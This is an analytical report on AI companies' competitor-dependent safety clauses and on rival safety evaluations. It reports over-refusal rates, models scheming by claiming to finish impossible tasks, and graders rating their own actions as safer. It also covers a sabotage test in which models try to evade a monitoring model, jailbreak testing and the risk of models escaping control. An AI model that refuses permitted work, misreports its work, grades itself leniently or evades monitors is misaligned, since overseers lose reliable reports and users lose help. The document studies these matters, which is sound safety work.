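- They gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because different models may have complementary strengths. One might be better at finding a flaw in a piece of software and the other at writing the code to exploit it.

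Suppose 100 people want to misuse an AI model, and 60 of them know about a rival's unprotected model and can use it. If a better-known company removes its effective safeguards, the other 40 can get help too. The number of people with a dangerous assistant rises by two-thirds, even though the most dangerous model on the market is no worse than before.

Accidents are different because most of the people harmed are not looking for a dangerous model. A chatbot might give bad health advice or worsen a user's mental illness, and the number of such cases grows with the number of users. Suppose a careless company has 100 million users and 10 serious accidents per million, while a careful one has 400 million users and 2 per million, for a total of 1,800 accidents. If the careful company drops to its rival's standard, the total rises to 5,000, and the rival's poor record does nothing to reduce that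 increase.

This argument applies only partly to OpenAI's clause, which concerns severe harm and would not cover most bad health advice. But the Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards against models that cause severe harm on their own initiative, such as by carrying out cyberattacks. A rival's weak safeguards are an especially poor excuse for weakening these safeguards, because each poorly controlled model adds another chance that one will escape human control. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might interact and make each other more dangerous.

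### How small increases accumulate

A company may be right that weakening its own safeguards adds very little risk. But other companies can say the same, and each starts from the level of risk after the previous company's change. Suppose the total risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year and each of six companies may weaken its safeguards if this raises the total by no more than a twentieth. The table also shows what happens if the companies underestimate their effect by half, so that each change actually adds a tenth.

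| Changes made | Total risk if estimates are accurate | Total risk if the real effect is twice the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| One company, once | 1.05% | 1.10% |
| Six companies, once each | 1.34% | 1.77% |
| Six companies, three times each | 2.41% | 5.56% |

With accurate estimates, the risk more than doubles even though no company adds more than about 0.1 percentage points at a time. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid falling behind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

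A fixed baseline would prevent the gradual version. If all six companies had to measure the total against the original 1% and keep it below 1.05%, the first change would use up the whole allowance. But someone would have to track the total, and no single company has the information or authority to do that.

### The case for such clauses

One argument for these policies is that safeguards are expensive and may prevent few attacks if attackers can use a rival's model instead. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It also reported that stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. If a company's safeguards turn away 100 attackers and 95 of them then succeed with a rival's model, the company has prevented only five attacks. With weaker safeguards, it might do more good by spending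 the money on safety research, and its customers would get a better product.

A company that never relaxes its safeguards could also fall behind and lose its influence over the industry. Karnofsky worries about this happening to careful developers. Publishing a clause that allows weaker safeguards is more honest than making a strict promise and quietly abandoning it under pressure. If the company has to announce that it is weakening its safeguards, outsiders at least get a chance to object.

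These are good reasons to allow some comparison with rivals, but weaker reasons to let the company make the comparison alone, particularly since strict safeguards can also make up for their commercial disadvantages by attracting customers and staff. Other industries also use marginal risk, but usually differently. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, whereas AI companies' clauses allow a comparison with a competitor that has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biosecurity is closer to the AI companies' reasoning, since one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but governments supervise such laboratories strictly.

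The case for such a clause is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight. Anyone can then download the model, measure what it can do and test how easily its safeguards can be removed, so a company doesn't have to rely on its own impression of a competitor. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow comparisons with open models for security measures, such as protection against theft. This makes sense because guarding a model's weights achieves little if thieves can download an equally capable model for free. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

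OpenAI would keep most of these benefits if it limited its clause to rival models that independent testers had examined. It would no longer have to judge the rival's capability and safeguards by itself, but it would still have to estimate how much its own change added to the total risk.

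## Anthropic's replacement of its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to stop whenever its own safeguards fell short, with an exception that depended on what its rivals did. Since then, it has promised to delay a dangerous model only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, so the promise doesn't apply if it can't tell. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets the company weaken a safeguard only once it has confirmed that a rival is careless.

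### How the exception became the rule

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the pledge, ruling out training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

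The pledge always had an exception for competition, which Anthropic widened in 2024. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state pushing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2024 clause from a footnote to the rule on how Anthropic changes its policy.

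Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pledge itself. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

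| Policy | What Anthropic does by default | What changes the default |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pauses if its safeguards fall short | An extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Pauses if its safeguards fall short | A rival at or near a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 onwards | Decides case by case | Clear or strong evidence that rivals are far behind, or that they are safe |

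In terms of the deployment rule, Anthropic argues that *h* is high and that *b* is larger than *a*. Both are judgements about rivals. Anthropic was sensible to settle the question before a rival forced it, because a company that rewrites its rules just before a launch has more to gain from the answer. But it did not have much time left. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

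Some of the policy applies whatever rivals do. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. For models that can automate research, it plans to log all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Its stricter standards are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

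### The three situations in Appendix A

The commitments that depend on competitors are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. Two of them can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

A model could cross this threshold if it were able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold could also be crossed if AI progress ran at twice its normal rate, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. Anthropic defines this as making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

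| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk as far as it can tell, and delay until it does |
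| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

When Anthropic is in the lead, its duty to delay ends once the lead is no longer significant, so a six-month lead would mean a delay of at most about six months, and probably less. Svenson's drivers overrated themselves, but the convenient mistake for Anthropic would be to overestimate its rivals' speed, because that would let it escape the duty. This error would look like prudence inside the company, and Musk advised his colleagues at OpenAI to err in the same direction in 2016.

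The commitment to match careful competitors applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them. A single careless developer near the frontier releases Anthropic from the commitment, and so does a secretive one, even if it is careful. Suppose there are four rivals near the frontier, all safe, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. If wishful thinking lowers the chance for each rival to 70%, the figure drops to 24%.

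Even when this commitment applies, Anthropic itself compares its safeguards with its rivals'. It could conclude that it has met the commitment by overrating its own safeguards (*k*) or underrating theirs (*m*). When a single competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic promises only to try to catch up.

None of these situations matches the industry's present state, which is roughly that several companies are similarly advanced, some of them careful and others hard to assess. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In April it added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to do so.

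### What happens when the evidence is unclear

The burden of proof matters because evidence about rivals is usually poor. Suppose that a rival is careful, and that a fair-minded investigation has a 30% chance of showing this, a 60% chance of being inconclusive and a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that the rival is careless. A company that must prove its rival careless before going ahead will be free to do so 10% of the time, compared with 70% if it must wait only when the rival is shown to be careful.

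Bias widens the gap. If the investigators dismiss a third of the reassuring results as inconclusive, the second company is free 80% of the time, while the first is still free only 10% of the time. The investigators only have to be a little too hard to convince, and nobody has to believe anything false about the rival. Because careful people are supposed to demand strong evidence of safety, the investigators might never suspect that they were holding a rival's evidence to a higher standard than their own.

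Anthropic's choice has an advantage when the rival is careless. With the same figures reversed, Anthropic would wrongly hold back only 10% of the time, whereas a company that had to prove its rival careless would do so 70% of the time and might let a more dangerous system get ahead. Whether wrongly holding back is worse than wrongly going ahead depends on how dangerous the careless rival is and whether going first would displace it.

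The rule also gives rivals a way to constrain Anthropic. A competitor that publishes a convincing safety case makes it harder for Anthropic to claim ignorance, and may benefit if Anthropic slows down as a result. Anthropic says it hopes such demonstrations will help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom. But for this to work, every other leading developer would also have to publish a safety case, and Anthropic would decide whether their arguments were strong enough.

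### Who has to approve the comparison

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. If it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, it must acknowledge this even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. This would stop the company from presenting a low marginal risk as if it meant its model was safe.

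If Anthropic judges the absolute risk from systems like its own to be high across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must disclose how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the people who approve the report also change.

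| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Trust |
| Approving a report in which marginal risk plays a major role | The board and the Trust must also approve |
| Whether a model is highly capable | Anthropic |
| Whether the public version leaves out too much | The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust |
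| Choosing outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
| Changing the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Requiring the trust's approval is a better safeguard than anything in OpenAI's clause, which doesn't require anyone outside the company's leadership to agree. But it may not remove the bias entirely. The auditors and agents whom Moore and colleagues studied tended to favour the side they worked for even without a financial stake, and the trustees will mostly rely on what Anthropic's staff tell them about rivals.

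A more serious weakness is that the extra approval depends on an earlier judgement about absolute risk. If Anthropic's staff underestimate the danger from their own models (an error in *a*), they will conclude that the absolute risk is low and see no need for a comparison with competitors. The board and the Trust, which are meant to check that comparison, would then receive no marginal-risk argument to review.

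Employees offer some protection against this. Anthropic must show the complete report to at least 200 of them, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance. The company said it made the change because it had grown and some of the information was sensitive. Two hundred readers are still many potential critics, though people who chose to work at Anthropic are more likely than most to think it is careful.

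### When outsiders must review the report

An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable. Any one of the four parties in the table can decide that the redactions are too heavy. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review at any time, although the results may stay private.

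The rules on conflicts of interest bar a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the work and their superiors may not have one either, and may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. They see the report with almost nothing removed and may criticise it publicly, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

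The timing of the outside review is weaker, because the chief executive may have approved the report by then and the models may already be in use. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It says it would like the outside review to come before the board's and may require this later.

Like an internal critic, a reviewer who sees only Anthropic's files can correct *k* far better than *m*, but the commitments in Appendix A depend heavily on *m*.

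### The first test of the threshold

Anthropic has revised its definition of automated research repeatedly. Version 3.0 defined it as a model being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools had sped up research dramatically but other factors had slowed it down, so that the overall pace stayed constant.

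That last decision made the threshold harder to cross, a week before outsiders were due to judge whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway progress, and a constant pace isn't runaway. But a company that wanted more time would also have found that argument attractive.

Anthropic then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine private data and interview its staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

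According to Nicholas Zinner's newsletter *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report. In the policy's own example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76 times in a year, and the threshold required 81. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

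Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

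These two statements are compatible, because a company can expect progress to double before any existing model has shown it. But they leave it unclear whether the rules for highly capable models now apply. Outside review becomes compulsory when a *model* crosses the threshold, whereas Anthropic has declared that its rate of progress crosses it. The commitment to delay when in the lead also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the November announcement may meet one of its two conditions. The other is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

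Anthropic went further than the policy required by inviting METR in before concluding that it had met the threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing a roadmap for going faster would make the dangers worse.

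He may be right, but Anthropic's fear of its rivals has now served as a reason both for not promising to pause and for not showing the public how fast it is progressing.

Anthropic seems to have made little use of the rules on marginal risk so far. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about the danger that its models might secretly work against people, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. None of them concerns competitors. Anthropic won't need to argue that other companies are worse until it or METR no longer believes that the absolute risk is low.

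### The dispute over the new policy

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the old pledge was less firm than it sounded. The company could always revise its policy, and it had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Withdrawing the pledge early may also be more honest than dropping it under pressure.

This describes the old pledge fairly, but the pledge also made any retreat from it visible. To go ahead without adequate safeguards, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception or change the policy in public. Under Appendix A, it need only find that its evidence about rivals isn't strong enough. It has to explain the comparison only if it has judged the absolute risk to be high and relied on marginal risk.

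The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the new version among his complaints about Anthropic, because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei pointed to costly choices that Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering questions about biology very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost a lot, though he thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't replace a rule that lets outsiders know when it will.

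Amodei (2026) defends the company's strategy more fully in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company's example pushes others to improve. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

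Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The reasoning behind version 3.0 comes closer to that than he allows, because it assumes that a careful developer does good by staying near the front. He acknowledges that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, but according to Calvin's list, Anthropic had commented only weeks before that "you can't do safety from second place".

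In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that if a company can lead by example from second place, as Amodei concedes, it has less reason to be first. He also thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, so persuading others to adopt them would not make up for the faster race. He likes the idea of recruits spreading good practices, but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think it values. Other companies would then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits.

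The underlying disagreement between Karnofsky and his critics is over whether partial improvements in safety help. If they do, a careful company that keeps competing may reduce the danger even without a promise to stop. Otherwise, the promise to stop was the most valuable part of the old policy.

### Testing the three explanations

Anthropic may have been right to change its policy, but only if its rivals are less careful than it is and unlikely to slow down if Anthropic paused. METR's findings are reassuring about Anthropic's own models as of July, but METR didn't compare them with other developers' models, so the factual claim behind the policy change remains untested.

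At the end of November 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic voluntarily slowed down, which a company that was only protecting its business would be unlikely to do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of its next one by six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

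The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped its pledge merely to make money, but the evidence is limited because Anthropic had continued to release models in the preceding months and said that no particular danger had prompted the delay. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it wants, and it may gain a reputation for caution in the meantime.

Self-serving bias could explain the rewrite too. Anthropic had to estimate how careful its rivals were, how fast they were moving and how much good it did by continuing to compete. It resolved all these uncertainties in favour of being free to continue. Karnofsky, who had named this bias in 2022, later pressed for the change at Anthropic. His awareness of the bias is some reason to trust his judgement, but knowing about it did not protect the negotiators whom Babcock and colleagues studied. He had also long believed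 that most rivals would not slow down whatever Anthropic did, so he did not invent that argument to justify the new policy.

METR's access made it possible to compare people who saw much the same facts about how fast AI is speeding up research but had different stakes in the answer. Researchers at Anthropic and METR mostly leaned the same way about July, which suggests that Anthropic's staff were not deceiving themselves much. The gap between the private figures and the public report was larger. Since METR saw the private report too, the most likely causes are confidentiality or a wish to make the public figures sound less alarming.

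Anthropic also acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Evidence that was hard to interpret is a more likely cause than bias, because METR, which had no product to launch, had not expected a substantial acceleration either, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even afterwards, METR's staff did not all interpret the evidence the same way. Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading the report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold already seemed to have been crossed.

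No comparable test exists for the judgement that Appendix A depends on. To run one, researchers would have to give the same evidence about a rival's safeguards to Anthropic's staff and to people with no stake in the company, and ask both groups whether it was strong enough to make Anthropic wait.

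## Tests of AI models by rivals, outside graders and the developers' own models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on the same day. Because each knew that readers could compare its findings with its rival's, the exchange is the best available check on how a developer judges a competitor.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) reported its own. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason in text before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison. Both relaxed some of the external filters that block dangerous requests, because these would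 have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe how the models themselves behave, and customers who use them with the filters on may be better protected.

### What each company found

Anthropic mainly used an automated tester built on a version of Claude Opus 4 that doesn't refuse requests. The tester started from 250 written prompts and simulated the user and the setting in long conversations. The ordinary Claude Opus 4 then scored each conversation for behaviours such as helping with crime or flattering the user. OpenAI tested whether models followed the right instructions when given conflicting ones, and whether they resisted "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting past a model's training). It also tested whether they made up facts and whether they schemed, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible programming task.

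| Behaviour | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were similarly cautious; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped most readily |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | Rare, but o3 had the most (about 4% of conversations, against under 1% for Sonnet 4) |
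| Sabotage that a monitor misses | Anthropic | The Claude models succeeded far more often |
| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini did better than the Claude models overall |
| Made-up facts | OpenAI | The Claude models made few up, but refused as many as 70% of questions |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse |

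Both companies found the rival's models better at something important. Anthropic wrote that o3 was often comparable to its own best public models or better. It even seems to have overrated o4-mini. In its summary, Anthropic described o4-mini as aligned as well as Claude or better, but in a later passage it wrote that o4-mini did worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. If Anthropic's researchers had been strongly biased, they would probably have underrated o4-mini instead.

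OpenAI also corrected an error that made its own models look better, where motivated reasoning would have led it to accept the result. In one jailbreak test, it disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Its automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes.

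Anthropic's handling of the sabotage test is harder to judge. Each model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the harm. Claude succeeded more often, which makes it look more dangerous, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own test setup. The setup didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which made o3 and o4-mini less capable. This explanation is plausible, since a model that does badly at the ordinary task will usually do badly at the sabotage too. But it is also the explanation Anthropic would have preferred, and only a rerun with a better setup could confirm it.

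The exchange is good evidence that two rivals can report unwelcome results about themselves, but weaker evidence of how they behave unobserved, because they had shown each other their findings before publication. Both companies also softened the bad news by saying that newer models had improved on several of the weaknesses. OpenAI cited GPT-5, and Anthropic cited Claude Opus 4.1.

### Tests built around the tester's own model

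Both companies warned against treating the results as a precise ranking, partly because they had designed many of the tests around their own models. Human testers had found OpenAI's conflicting-instruction prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI gave the same prompts to Claude. With help from Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, OpenAI had also developed almost all of its 13 scheming scenarios by trying them on its smaller reasoning models. Anthropic had designed a set of scenarios about blackmail and leaked documents with Claude's known faults in mind.

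Safety tests that compare rival models can favour either one. Suppose that two models each fall for 10% of all possible tricks, independently of each other. Company A collects 100 tricks that work on its own model and tries them on company B's. A's model fails all 100 and B's fails about 10, so B's looks ten times as safe. A then trains its model on the collection until it fails only two. Now A's model looks five times as safe as B's, even though it may be no better at resisting tricks outside the collection.

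OpenAI said it had expected Claude to do well on the tests of conflicting instructions because the prompts targeted OpenAI's own models. But the scheming scenarios had a similar origin, and OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models on those. Readers can't tell whether a developer's tests favour its own models or its rivals' unless they know how much the developer has trained against those tests.

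Anthropic's software favoured Claude more directly. Anthropic connected the models to tools such as a command line with a program it had built for Claude, and the program didn't use the method OpenAI recommends for its own models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic thought this complicated its most elaborate scenarios but didn't substantially change its findings on flattery or misuse.

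### How to tilt a comparison without a false statement

The companies hadn't made these tests for the exchange. Anthropic introduced its automated tester in the system card for Claude 4, and OpenAI publishes its results on conflicting instructions when it releases a model. A developer that compares its model with its rivals' in a system card makes the same choices as the companies did in the exchange, but no rival publishes its own table alongside. The comparison can be misleading even if every number in the table is accurate.

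The choice of test can change how rival models compare, so a developer with results from several tests could truthfully publish only those it preferred. Anthropic also used another automated tester, which generated its own lines of attack and examined each model 50 times. OpenAI's o3 showed no advantage over the Claude models on this test, although it had done as well as or better than them on many of the others.

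Even on a single test, the winner may depend on what the developer counts. Suppose two models each get half of the questions they attempt right, but one attempts 30 questions out of 100 and the other attempts all of them. The second model gives more right answers than the first (50 to 15), but also more wrong answers by the same margin.

| | Attempts 30 | Attempts 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 15 | 50 |
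| False answers | 15 | 50 |
| Refusals | 70 | 0 |
| Share of attempts that are right | 50% | 50% |

Two models can have the same ratio of right to wrong answers even if one refuses far more questions. The cautious model's developer could then say, for example, that it gives 70% fewer wrong answers, and the other developer could say that its model gives more than three times as many right ones. OpenAI's results on a quiz of short factual questions were similar, with the Claude models refusing far more often than o3 but having about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

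Test settings also affect the scores. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model acted as a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. OpenAI's models can receive such rules in a "developer message", and using one raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. OpenAI left these scores out of the main comparison because Claude has no equivalent. It could have defended including them, since businesses can use developer messages in practice. Anthropic ran its main tests with Claude's extended reasoning turned off, whereas o3 and o4-mini reason before every answer. That may have put Claude at a disadvantage, although reasoning didn't always help. In the tutor test, Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with it by a wide margin.

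A developer can also try harder to make one model misbehave than another. If each attempt has a 5% chance of drawing out a dangerous answer, ten attempts will produce at least one such answer 40% of the time, and fifty attempts will do so 92% of the time. A company that knows its own model well may find weaknesses faster, which would make the model look worse. The company may also stop looking sooner because it has other work before the launch.

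A developer that tests its rivals' models decides which ones to include. Anthropic chose four OpenAI models that it considered representative of the most widely used ones. It left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools didn't support it. If Anthropic had reported only an average for each company, the worse results of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would have hidden how well o3 did. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so a customer choosing between the companies' latest models would have learned little from the results.

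There are good reasons for each of these choices, so a researcher who wants her company's model to win can make them in its favour without noticing. Recording the tests, settings and rival models before seeing any scores would make this less likely. Bowman and colleagues suggest another remedy, releasing the tests so that other developers and outsiders can run them.

### When a developer's own model does the grading

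Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models, because people can't read thousands of long conversations. Anthropic's grader in the exchange, Claude Opus 4, was also one of the models under test. A model may grade its own work too favourably even though it has no financial stake in the company.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* describes an experiment with 10 leading models and 4,500 samples covering ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer use. The models rated the same actions once as their own and once as another model's, and systematically gave lower risk ratings to actions presented as their own. For example, after the researchers forced models to click a link in a fraudulent email, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

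An error of that size could let risky actions go unreviewed. Suppose a developer sends every action rated 7 out of 10 or higher for risk to a human reviewer. An action that deserves an 8 would be rated 6.4 and would not be sent. If a developer underestimated its own risk by the same 20%, *k* in the deployment rule would be 1.25. Combined with the worked example's overestimate of the rival's risk by a third, this would bring *k·m* to 1.67, the point at which the decision changes. Ratings out of ten aren't probabilities, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

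The bias is strong when the action appears as the model's own earlier reply and the model rates it in answer to a follow-up question. It is much weaker when a new conversation presents the action as work to assess, even if the prompt names the model as the author. A developer can therefore easily avoid much of the problem by starting a new conversation for the grading. Giving the model more time to reason doesn't reliably help. The developer may not realise that a new conversation is needed, because the bias often disappears when the developer checks its grader on examples that another model wrote.

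Anthropic took sensible precautions in the exchange. Claude graded finished conversations without seeing which model had taken part, except in rare cases where a model named itself. For the tester that invented its own attacks, Anthropic also mixed different models' answers in each batch so that no model would be graded unusually harshly. o3 still did well, so favouritism towards Claude can't have been strong enough to dominate the results, though it may have narrowed o3's lead.

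However, a grader that recognises only blunt refusals will favour models that refuse bluntly, even if the models' names are hidden. The errors OpenAI found in its jailbreak grader affected every model but were more common for Claude. In one case, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked how to turn them away legally. Sonnet 4 refused outright and then suggested some lawful criteria for choosing tenants, which the grader counted as a success. Opus 4 suggested lawful criteria without refusing first, and the grader counted that as a failure.

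A model used as a grader may also apply its developer's standard of good behaviour. Anthropic's finding that o3 refuses too much depends on which refusals Claude classifies as needless, and Anthropic trained Claude to make that judgement. OpenAI's models might classify them differently. Blind grading can't remove this bias, but graders from several developers, or people who have agreed on a standard beforehand, could reveal it.

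The same problem affects Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, because Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings. If Claude overrates its contribution, the index overstates how far Anthropic has automated its research. That would make the company's models look more capable and perhaps more dangerous, so a model's bias in favour of its own work doesn't always make its developer look safer. The index could also rise without any change in the research if a newer model took over the grading and gave higher ratings. Anthropic could estimate the size of the problem by having people or a rival's model regrade a random sample.

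### Grades from an outside panel

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on people who don't work for the companies it grades. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from company documents, public test results, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas against an absolute standard, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. The table also includes scores from the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier.

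| Company | Grade, 2026 | Score, 2026 | Score, summer 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not graded | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | No |
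| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

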